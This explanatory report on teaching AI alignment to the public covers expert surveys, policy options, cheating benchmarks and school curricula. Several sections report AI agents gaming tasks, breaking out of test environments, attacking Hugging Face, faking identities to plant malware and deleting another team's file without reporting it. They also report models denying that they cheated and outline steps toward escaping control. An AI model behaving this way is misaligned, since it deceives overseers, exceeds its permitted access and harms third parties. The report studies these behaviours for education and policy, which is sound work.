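| Behaviour so far | Current models sometimes break the rules of a task in order to complete it, and a few have attacked computers outside their tests. | Established |
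| What that behaviour means | It may be a fault that developers can train away, or an early form of something worse. | Disputed |
| Loss of control | A system would have to pursue something unintended, escape notice, act outside its limits and withstand attempts to stop it. | The first three have happened on a small scale. Whether the last will happen is disputed. |
| Size of the risk | Experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe run from almost zero to 99 percent. | The disagreement is established, the size disputed |
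| Policies | Each proposal would require particular things of particular companies. | The requirements are established, their effects disputed |
| Acceptable risk | Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit. | Value question |

The table contains almost no technical vocabulary, and a citizen can do without these terms. "Instrumental convergence", for example, can be explained by saying that a system can't complete a task once it is switched off, so a system trained to complete tasks may learn to avoid being switched off. The boat that circled for points is enough to illustrate the entry on training.

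Explaining how alarming incidents come about would probably teach people more than listing them, though a list would be easier to write. Li and colleagues built their survey around types of failure partly because research on learning suggests that people who understand a mechanism can reason about it in new settings. Someone who has only heard about last year's incidents will have little to help them understand different ones next year.

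A good test result can make a model look safer or more capable than it is. The model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, the obstacle that the Singapore Consensus described. It may also have cheated, for instance by looking up a published solution. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment that gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks and audited every run. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the time on average, but only 26.1 percent of the time without cheating. Researchers usually look for cheating by inspecting the runs themselves or by having a language model judge them, but *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) warns that both methods can be unreliable. Its alternative is to plant shortcuts in the tasks and automatically record when a model takes one.

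### From a broken rule to loss of control

The UK AI Security Institute produced some of the clearest evidence that current models break rules. In July 2026 it published results for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden in a simulated computer system. The institute counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the tests, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8 percent. The true rates may be higher, because the institute's automatic monitor can miss cases. When researchers asked the models about it, most did not acknowledge cheating, according to *Every frontier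 AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

One of these cases shows why an explanation should keep behaviour separate from motive. The institute had set up a task wrongly, so no model could complete it. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside the institute's systems, which set off a security alarm but did no damage. Some readers will see this as a program persistently following its instructions, and others as a system that ignores limits when they get in its way. The facts fit both readings, and the institute cautions that cheating does not imply a human-like intention to deceive.

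Other agents did reach real targets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) recounts the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. In August the institute and OpenAI disclosed further escapes on the same day. One agent had faked identities to plant malware, and another had broken into a real website (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, called this a growing problem of control. "Deception" is a fair word for faking an identity, as long as readers understand that it describes what the agent did.

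Users also report misbehaviour in ordinary work, but that evidence is much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents from public posts, which it describes as reports, not verified events. A language model rated 41 percent of them as negligible and 3.4 percent as severe. The collection cannot show how common such incidents are, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place over the same period.

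Getting from these incidents to loss of control would take several steps. An explanation can list them in order and say how far things had gone by the end of 2026:

1. Training leaves a system with a goal or habit that its developers did not intend. This happens regularly.
2. Tests and monitors miss it. This happens too. In the British tests, neither questioning the models nor reading their written reasoning exposed every case of cheating.
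3. The system has the access and the skill to act outside its limits. This has happened briefly, as at Hugging Face.
4. The system keeps going when people try to stop it, for example by copying itself to other computers. Researchers look for early signs. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers escape scenarios that test for self-replication, and also how agents change as they expand their own memory and tools. No publicly known system has held out against its operators in this way outside a test.
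5. People cannot reverse the situation. This has never happened.

The list also helps explain why experts' estimates are so far apart. Suppose one expert thinks each of the five steps has a 90 percent chance of happening on a dangerous scale, given that the previous one has, while another puts each at 50 percent. Multiplying the five figures gives the first expert an overall chance of 59 percent and the second a chance of 3 percent. These numbers are invented, and the result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Anyone who divides the same argument into ten steps without raising the figure for each will get a much smaller answer.

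### Where the experts disagree

Field's survey of 111 AI experts is useful for finding the disputed points. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, eight of which appear below. In the survey, artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
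| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | Mostly value |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% | Fact |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | Fact |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Both |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | Fact |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | Fact |
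| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | Fact |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% | Both |

Field identified the two clusters from correlations between these answers. The "controllable tool" view combines the statements on tools, the off switch and overstated risks, and people who held it also tended to want AGI sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" view combines the statements on self-preservation and on researchers' concern. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is low enough that many people must hold beliefs from both views.

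The off switch is probably the best place to start a debate, because it is a question of fact that anyone can understand and experts disagree sharply about it. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who never wanted AGI built rated it 1.8.

Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. The survey asked about four concepts, and the following shares had never heard of them or knew only the name:

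- the alignment problem: 33 percent
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems that are more capable than their supervisors: 58 percent
- instrumental convergence: 63 percent
- coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed: 77 percent

Twenty-one percent of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. The paper's abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of it, so an organiser who quotes the abstract will overstate the experts' ignorance. Either way, most of these specialists manage without such terms, so citizens hardly need them.

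The survey cannot show how many experts are on each side, because only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. If just half of those who did not reply think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the share among everyone Field contacted would be about 53 percent, not 77. Comparisons between professions are even less reliable, because the averages for safety researchers apparently come from only seven people (all are multiples of one-seventh). The survey also predates the incidents of 2026, and fewer experts may now think that AGI is too far away to worry about.

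### A shared evidence base

Participants who each bring their own experts can spend the whole debate arguing about whom to believe. The most obvious source for them to share is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs a group of about 100 experts who review published research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people can manage them. Some 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel. The experts do not recommend policies, which makes the report easier for opposing sides to accept.

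The report is particularly helpful on loss of control because it records the disagreement without settling it. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, others likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. According to both editions, the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause it.

An organiser can give each side the same passages before a debate and ask them to mark whatever they reject, with their evidence. The briefing can then present the marked passages as disputed, along with the objections, and the rest as established.

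The report's most serious limit as a source is its age. The second edition appeared five months before the attack on Hugging Face and the British results on cheating, so a briefing based on it alone would leave out the most important observations of the year. The Singapore Consensus and the British institute's own publications fill part of that gap. A document that so many people have to agree on also tends to be worded cautiously, and a reader may take "the evidence is limited" to mean that the danger is small. The report relies on published research, although developers hold a good deal of unpublished evidence about their own models. It is also long and technical, so somebody still has to choose which passages to use. Ideally, two people with opposite views would do that together.

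### The policies on offer

Citizens need to know what the main proposals would do before they can say which they prefer. Each proposal raises a factual dispute and a value question, and a debate goes better if participants discuss the two separately.

| Policy | What it would do | Disputed fact | Value question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light national rules | Replace state laws with one limited set of duties | Are companies' own precautions enough? | How far should private companies decide about a public risk? |
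| Disclosure, as in California's SB 53 | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Does publicity change what developers do? | How much commercial secrecy should the public tolerate? |
| Outside evaluation | Have independent testers examine the most capable models | Can testers find the problems that matter? | Who should have the last word on a release? |
| A temporary pause | Stop some or all advanced development until certain conditions are met | Would rivals stop too, and would researchers use the time well? | How long should people wait for the benefits? |
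| A ban on superintelligence | Prohibit systems far more capable than people | Can anyone define such a system and detect a hidden project? | May one generation refuse the technology on behalf of the next? |

A policy's name can hide what people disagree about. Few people would object to "independent evaluation", but Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of letting outsiders evaluate its models will produce meaningful oversight. An explanation should cover who chooses the evaluators, what they may examine, whether they can publish what they find, and what happens if a model fails.

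### A worked example: how often AI agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The results for 20 models ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Readers need help to know what follows from these figures, even though they look simple enough for a headline.

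The first thing to explain is what the company counted. It tested each model on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of every version. According to Faisal, cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

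The published score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. Faisal writes that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the system in 0.8 percent of *scenarios*, but that would be a fifth of one scenario. The distinction matters because different patterns of cheating can produce the same average. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 scores 4 percent, as does a model that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. The first has a specific fault that its users could learn to avoid, while the second might cheat anywhere. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 percent, and the score alone doesn't show which pattern each model is closer to. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so a journalist can check.

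Chance also affects the ranking. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent and presumably has a wide range too, so the difference between their scores is weak evidence that one model ranks above the other.

| Statement | Does it follow? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| On these tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra | Yes | The gap is much too large for chance |
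| Some capable agents seldom cheat on such tasks | Yes | Six models scored 4.1 percent or less |
| GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 0.8 percent of everyday jobs | No | The 25 scenarios are not a random sample of everyday jobs |
| A team of agents would cheat as rarely as a single one | No | Agents can copy one another |
| The model with the lowest score is the safest | No | Models that do well on one hazard can do badly on another |
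| A model that cheats on small tasks would be dangerous in a more powerful position | Disputed | There is some evidence for it, but nobody knows how far it holds |

How often AI models cheat depends heavily on the tasks and instructions, so measured rates don't apply directly to everyday use. In the experiment that Kouremetis describes, a strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, though for four models a prompt against cheating made it more common. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3 percent of its records from a set of hacking tasks called Cybench. NIST warned that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model. A speaker could therefore use genuine figures to alarm an audience, by quoting 33 percent, or to reassure it, by quoting 0.3 percent.

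Agents that work together may behave very differently from agents that work alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents on six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate was 94 percent if that cheat had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

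The inference from cheating on small tasks to larger dangers matters most for alignment. Cawley (2026) makes it in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It has some support from research that Anthropic published in August, cited by Faisal, in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, because a more capable model can find cheats that do more harm and are harder to detect. But Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1 percent and its successor 4.1 percent, so developers may be able to train most of the habit away. Alternatively, the newer model may just be better at recognising tests. Gray Swan keeps its test items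 private so that developers can't train on them, but a model could still recognise that it is being tested.

Readers should also know that Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself but sells private evaluations to AI developers. A short explanation for a general audience could run as follows:

> In December 2026 the company Gray Swan published tests of 20 AI models on 25 kinds of computer task. It counted how often the models cheated, for example by deleting another team's file to free up space. The model that cheated least did so in fewer than 1 run in 100, and the one that cheated most did so in about 63 in 100. Small differences between models may be due to chance, and the tests did not measure how often models cheat in everyday use. Gray Swan also sells tests to AI developers. Experts disagree about whether a model that cheats on small tasks would be dangerous if people gave it more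 power.

Everything in this version is established except the question in the last sentence, which it presents as disputed. It also leaves out the models' names, because an audience discussing policy doesn't need them and they will soon be out of date.

### Human-like words and frightening texts

Critics of describing AI with words for human behavior, such as "cheat", argue that this language leads readers to overestimate AI systems or to imagine intentions behind their output. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether it changes what people think of AI in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

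The researchers, from New York University and Boston University, took published articles about language models and recommendation systems and made two versions of each. One version used phrases such as "how they think and make the decisions they do" where the other had "the mechanisms behind them". American volunteers answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version. The questions covered who is responsible when AI does harm, loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Another group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks. After the researchers removed people who failed a reading test, 815 remained.

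The human-like wording made little difference. The researchers compared 13 outcomes using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. When they combined the data for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. The test covered one reading session, so years of such language could still have an effect.

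The articles about dangers did change some opinions. Their 97 readers came away with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if the first change was real than if there was none, and about 37 times more likely in the case of the second. The results were inconclusive for opinions about loss of control, which one might have expected such articles to change most.

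Part of the change in answers about safety testing could come from the questions themselves, because the researchers asked different ones before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. This doesn't affect the comparison of the two wordings, because both groups answered the same questions. The result on society is stronger, since that question was the same both times.

An organiser should therefore worry more about which facts and arguments to include than about removing every human-like verb. Some of these verbs still need care, because they can be inaccurate. "The AI wanted to escape" implies that AI systems have goals of their own, a point on which Field's experts disagree, while everyone can accept "the agent ran code that connected to the internet". Anyone who wants a rule against human-like language in a school or newsroom can defend it on grounds of accuracy,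 without claiming that it changes opinions.

Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. Field also gave respondents one of four short texts at random: three that warned about technology and an ordinary magazine article on AI that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but Field could not establish that the texts caused the increase. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so the survey could have missed a moderate effect.

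Some people also worry that frightening texts about extinction make readers care less about present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, who read news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. An organiser can therefore cover both subjects without expecting concern about one to reduce concern about the other. The experiments could not show whether legislators' time or donors' money moves from one to the other. This could happen even if people remain concerned about both, because a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence has less time for discrimination.

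### Whether writing about misaligned AI makes models worse

Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or refuse to be switched off. Some researchers suspect that models learn such behaviour from these descriptions. If they are right, every public explanation of misalignment could make it slightly more likely.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a small model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text with most of the material about AI removed. For the other two, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the training data, in which AI systems faced difficult choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one version's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then gave each version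 4,174 scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful action. The added documents resembled 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers used the rest to check whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Harmful choices in scenarios like the added documents | Harmful choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
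| Web text with most mentions of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The version trained without most of the text about AI made fewer harmful choices, which gives the objection some support. However, the researchers had removed neutral discussion of AI along with the warnings and the science fiction, so the warnings may not be to blame. Adding stories of bad behaviour was the direct test, and it had a small effect in scenarios that matched the stories and none in the others. Each scenario offered two actions, so a model choosing at random would pick the harmful one half the time, and 51 percent is close to chance.

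The increase also disappeared after post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The version trained with the added bad stories then made fewer harmful choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues did find that adding such documents in other ways led to a lasting increase, so some risk remains. The good stories had the most durable effect. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on them made harmful choices 9 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary version.

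These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and larger ones that act on their own could respond differently. But the experiment used nearly 2,800 documents showing bad behaviour for each matching scenario, far more than any public information campaign would produce, and still had little effect. If stories about misaligned AI turn out to do harm, the developers, who control the training data, can filter it or add better examples, so other people don't have to stop discussing the subject.

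## Teaching alignment in schools, universities and adult courses

Schools and courses can return to the minimum content over several weeks, while a leaflet or a public meeting can cover it once. Schools also reach people who would not sign up to learn about AI. Most teenagers already use AI, though estimates vary. The European Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners* puts the share at 68 percent. A 2025 survey by Google and the youth agency Livity found that 88 percent of Europeans aged 13 to 15, and 96 percent of those aged 16 to 18, used AI tools for learning or creative tasks at least a few times a week.

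### The international framework for schools

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, presented a common framework for teaching about AI in primary and secondary schools. CodeAI, the American non-profit formerly called Code.org, managed the project, and experts from several countries helped to write it. No country has to adopt it. The English text, the OECD and European Union's *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (2026), sets out 19 competences in four domains:

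| Domain | Competences | What pupils learn to do | An activity from the framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engage with AI | 7 | Recognise AI, check its output and judge its effects on people and the environment | Check an AI tool's restaurant tips for their own town |
| Create with AI | 4 | Develop their own ideas with AI and respect other people's work | Generate a picture of "hope" and explain how the prompt shaped it |
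| Manage AI | 4 | Decide which tasks to give to AI, and monitor the results | Sort everyday tasks into those for AI, for people or for both |
| Shape AI | 4 | Examine, test and improve AI systems | Decide what would make a music recommender successful |

Each competence has basic, intermediate and advanced levels, each with a classroom activity. The levels do not correspond to ages, because pupils of the same age may know very different amounts about AI.

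### What the framework covers of alignment

None of the 19 competences deals with an AI system that pursues something its designers did not intend. The glossary has no entry for alignment or loss of control, including in the German edition, the OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026). The glossary does define an AI agent as an advanced system that can plan and carry out complex tasks on its own from a general goal. The document cites the first International AI Safety Report, but only in a statement about how hard some algorithms are to explain.

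The framework still contains much of what a teacher needs to introduce alignment. One of its statements of basic knowledge explains reinforcement learning but does not mention that a system can earn a high reward for doing the wrong thing. A teacher can add this in a minute with the example of the boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

The second competence of "Shape AI" covers testing more fully. At the basic level, pupils define what would count as success for a system. They then judge a system by such criteria, using people's reviews or standard tests. At the advanced level, they design their own criteria and compare results for different inputs and users. This prepares them well to read test results like Gray Swan's, though they would still need to learn about the limits of such tests.

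Two activities come close to teaching misalignment. In one, pupils identify effects of AI that differ from a user's immediate goals, but they study a shopping tool that uses browsing history, so the problem is privacy. The other is more useful, and covers a navigation app that finds faster routes for some drivers but sends noise and congestion into certain neighbourhoods. Pupils can ask what the app's designers measured, what they left out, and whether a better measure would solve the problem.

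In "Manage AI", pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. The exercise assumes that the override will work. That is reasonable for today's cars, but experts disagree about whether people could reliably override more advanced systems.

A pupil who mastered all 19 competences could therefore check a chatbot's answer, explain how biased data leads to unfair results and design a simple test without having heard of the alignment problem. Leaving it out is defensible for young children, who are more likely to encounter unreliable or manipulative products, but less so for 17-year-olds who are about to vote on AI policy. One extra statement of knowledge and one activity in "Shape AI" would be enough to close the gap.

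### Whether AI is a "non-human tool"

At the basic level of the second "Engage with AI" competence, pupils learn that AI is "a non-human tool" that produces outputs from patterns in data and "lacks authentic context or understanding". The teacher presents common phrases such as "AI thinks", and pupils decide which are misleading and find better descriptions. At the advanced level, they explain how different systems work without attributing human traits to them.

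There are good reasons to teach that AI systems are not human. Some young people treat chatbots as people. The OECD and European Union cite an American survey in which 72 percent of teenagers had used an AI companion, a program designed for personal conversation, and some had chosen to discuss a serious matter with one instead of with a person. The distinction also helps to explain misalignment. People who race a boat know without being told that they should finish the course, but the agent trained to race one did not. A pupil who expects an AI system to share human common sense will be less prepared for this kind of failure.

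The word "tool" causes more difficulty. Most tools do nothing until somebody picks them up, and then do roughly what that person makes them do. But a month after the framework came out, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. A pupil who thinks of AI only as a tool may conclude that somebody must have misused the agents. Calling AI a tool also comes close to taking a side on whether future AIs will have goals of their own, which experts disagree about.

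Calling those agents tools does not help a pupil predict what they will do. Defenders of the word can fairly argue that it keeps responsibility for the damage with the people who built and trained the agents and gave them access to the internet.

Another phrase in the same competence could do more harm. At the advanced level, pupils practise explaining AI tools by "focussing on programmed processes rather than human qualities", which could reinforce the common mistaken belief that programmers write the rules an AI system follows. An activity in "Manage AI" corrects this mistake. A classmate plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class sees what happens when a picture fits none of them. Pupils then consider how a system could learn from collected data instead. Teachers would do well to use this activity first.

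It would be safer for teachers to say, "AI is not human. People build and train AI systems, but a system can do things nobody asked it to." People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe and people who don't could both accept that.

### Criticism of the framework

More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on a draft published in May 2025. Many responses were positive, but critics thought the draft presented AI's role in pupils' lives too favourably. They wanted pupils to learn healthy scepticism and to question how companies design and use AI systems. Others asked for more on AI's environmental harms, pupils' reflection about their own habits, and how learning should progress from one stage to the next.

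Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, describes the changes that followed. The final version has the three levels and the classroom activities, emphasises well-being more, and presents choosing not to use AI as responsible. The critics' main objection still partly applies, because eight of the 19 competences are about creating with AI or managing its use, although one of those eight is deciding whether to use it at all.

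Most responses to the consultation came from professionals. Teachers gave 41 percent of the survey responses, young people 3 percent and parents 1 percent. The framework also has ties to the technology industry. CodeAI has long taken donations from technology companies, and the expert group included an employee of the computer maker Lenovo until March 2025. The finished text does not read like advertising. One activity has pupils look for features that companies may have designed to keep them using an app, such as a count of consecutive days or a chatbot that agrees too readily. But the framework says little about whether companies should build a product at all, which an organisation that depends on the industry's goodwill might find harder to write about than biased data.

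### The PISA test of 2029

What schools teach will depend partly on what international tests measure. PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, tests reading, mathematics and science, plus a new subject each round. The OECD has chosen media and AI literacy for 2029. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the survey, expects it to cover more than 90 countries and economies.

According to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, pupils taking the test will work in a simulated online environment that includes social media and generative AI tools. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) gives a first draft of what the test will cover, with five competences: acting ethically and responsibly, finding and using information, analysing and evaluating it, taking part and collaborating, and creating.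 In the sample task, a pupil receives instructions in a chat window, examines a news page, searches for other pages and sends a response.

This is a realistic test of whether somebody can check a news story, but it has much less to do with alignment. AI appears in the draft's key concepts mostly as something that generates, filters and personalises messages, and Vargas-Madriz and colleagues largely leave the more technical understanding of AI systems to the school framework. They do include the idea that training data and design choices build values and biases into a system, and a teacher could extend this idea to the choice of a reward.

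A country could do very well in the new PISA test in 2029 even if its pupils have never learned that an AI system can score highly without doing what its designers wanted. A ministry that wants to know whether they have learned this will have to add its own questions. The first volume of PISA 2025 results came out in 2026, with more to follow in 2027, so the new test, which pupils now aged about 12 will take, is unlikely to produce results before 2030.

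### A national programme: China

China's education ministry issued guidelines on AI education for primary and secondary schools in 2025. The youngest pupils are meant to gain experience of AI, those in the middle years to understand and apply it, and the oldest to create with it. Companion rules bar primary pupils from using open-ended generative tools on their own. The city of Beijing required its schools to provide at least eight hours of AI lessons a year from autumn 2025.

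The European framework describes what pupils should be able to do but leaves the hours to each school system. Beijing's rule guarantees teaching time, which new subjects often lack, though hours alone don't show that pupils have learned anything. China also closely links teaching about AI with supplying it. A Beijing Normal University (2026) report comparing school policy in China, the United States and the EU treats language models made for education as "curriculum infrastructure". This could give pupils in poorer schools access to the same tools as everyone else, but it could also make it harder for teachers to criticise the tools if school authorities are promoting them.

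Eight hours a year would leave room for at least one lesson on alignment.

### A lesson on stated and intended goals

The following lesson for 15-year-olds is an untried example. It takes about 50 minutes and needs no computers.

The aim is for pupils to be able to explain how a system can score highly without doing what its designers wanted, and to find this problem in a case they have not seen before.

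For the activity, the teacher tells the class that a school wants a robot to learn to clean its yard, which has 40 pieces of litter. The developers give the robot one point for each item that goes into the bin. Each group gets six cards. The front of each card shows only the points a strategy earns, and the back shows the strategy and how much litter it leaves.

| Points (front) | Strategy (back) | Litter left in the yard (back) |
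|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stand still | 40 |
| 8 | Pick up only large items | 32 |
| 12 | Clean only the area around the bin | 28 |
| 30 | Walk round the whole yard picking up litter | 10 |
| 40 | Pick up ten sheets of paper and tear each into four | 30 |
| 90 | Tip out the bin and refill it, again and again | 40 |

1. Before seeing the cards, pupils write down whether the points are a good measure of a clean yard. Most will probably think so.
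2. Each group shuffles its cards, draws two without looking at the backs, and keeps the one with more points. It then draws the remaining cards one at a time, always keeping the higher score.
3. The groups turn over the card they have kept. Every group has 90 points and a yard as dirty as before.
4. Each group writes a better rule and passes it to another group, which looks for a way to score highly under the new rule and leave the yard dirty.
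5. The teacher tells the story of the boat race, which really happened, and the class compares it with the robot.

The teacher can also have half of the groups stop after two cards. Each of these groups has a one in three chance of ending up with the refilling strategy, while a group that goes through all six cards is certain to. A more thorough search is more likely to find an unwanted strategy that the score fails to rule out.

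Many pupils will say that the robot cheated on purpose or that it broke down. The cards help correct both mistakes, because the pupils themselves chose the refilling strategy by keeping the higher number, without knowing what the strategy was, and the scoring worked as the rule required. Pupils may also conclude that the developers only needed a more careful rule. The fourth step tests that idea. If one group decides to count the litter on the ground instead, another group may suggest pushing it under a hedge.

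To check what pupils have learned, the teacher can ask them to answer this question alone and in writing:

> A company trains a homework helper and rewards it each time a pupil clicks "this helped". How could the helper's score rise without pupils learning more? What could the company measure to find out whether pupils are learning?

A good answer might be that the helper gives pupils finished solutions, which they like, and that the company could test the pupils without it. Someone who writes that a hacker might attack the helper, or that it might get a fact wrong, is describing misuse or unreliability and needs another example.

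The lesson covers only established points. It cannot show that advanced AI will be dangerous, and a teacher who ends by telling students that it will be has moved on to a disputed question. The lesson is largely about criteria and testing, so it fits the second competence of "Shape AI", and a school that follows the framework can use it without creating a new subject.

### University courses

Some universities now offer dedicated courses on alignment. Stanford has an introductory course on AI safety, and in autumn 2025 Harvard offered one taught by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who was also working at OpenAI. A typical syllabus begins with how developers train language models, including with human ratings, and how the chosen reward can go wrong. It then covers attacks that make a model ignore its rules, attempts to interpret a model's internal workings, tests for dangerous abilities,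 and ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Law and policy usually take up a few sessions.

Such courses often assume that students can program and know some machine learning. A lecturer in law or politics can instead use *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, a textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety that is free online. Hendrycks has a well-known position in the debate, so it would be sensible to assign a critical text as well, such as the review by Bareis and colleagues.

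Far more students learn about the harms of AI in courses on ethics, design or machine learning in general than in courses on alignment. Zare, Ramesh and Faklaris (2026), in *Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education*, examined how such courses connect technical systems with harm to society and the skills people need at work. They identified 16 suitable courses and have so far studied the syllabi, aims and assignments of six in depth.

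All six courses covered technical material and social harms, but often without connecting them. The more technical courses, such as one on fairness in machine learning, explained more clearly how harms arise, but paid less attention to communication and to how organisations govern AI. Courses with a stronger social critique discussed surveillance or content moderation at length, sometimes without tracing the harm to a particular choice of data, design or test. Skills such as reasoning about the people a system affects were often part of a project, but teachers seldom assessed them explicitly. The courses that best connected technical material to social harms were built around cases or projects.

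These early results cover only six courses, three of them from the degree programme where the project began. Zare and colleagues selected courses that dealt with social impacts such as bias, fairness, privacy or governance, so unsurprisingly every course covered some harm. A purely technical course on alignment would have been excluded. The study therefore cannot show how often universities teach alignment, though the gap it describes resembles the one Silva found between safety and ethics research.

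A single assignment can combine the three parts. For example, students could build a simple video recommender and reward it for the time people spend watching. They would then look for simulated users who watch more but rate their evening as worse, and write a page advising a video company's managers on what else to measure and who should be able to change the system. The lecturer would mark both the program and the advice. This assignment teaches alignment and social harm as one subject, because the harm comes from the difference between what the program maximises and what people want.

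### Courses for future specialists

Much alignment teaching takes place outside universities. The best-known provider, BlueDot Impact, is a non-profit that grew out of reading groups in 2021 and had trained over 10,000 people by 2026. Its courses take 25 to 40 hours. Participants read set texts or do exercises, then discuss them in small groups with a trained facilitator. A school pupil taught Beijing's minimum of eight hours a year would need three to five years to spend as much time on AI in general.

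BlueDot openly aims to build a workforce for making advanced AI safe. That is a different task from educating the public, even where the reading is the same:

| | Training specialists | Educating the public |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | People who applied because the subject interests them | People who may never have thought about it |
| What the course may assume | The problem deserves more work | Nothing about how serious the problem is |
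| What counts as success | Participants go on to do useful work | Participants can argue both sides and separate facts from values |
| A sign of failure | Participants cannot do the work | Participants know only one side's arguments |

A course meant to recruit people to work on a risk can reasonably spend most of its time on how to reduce the risk and little on whether it is real, just as a medical school teaches treatment without debating whether disease matters. But a school or library that used the same course unchanged would present only one side of a disputed question. Teachers who borrow the materials should add the strongest objections and label the disputed points.

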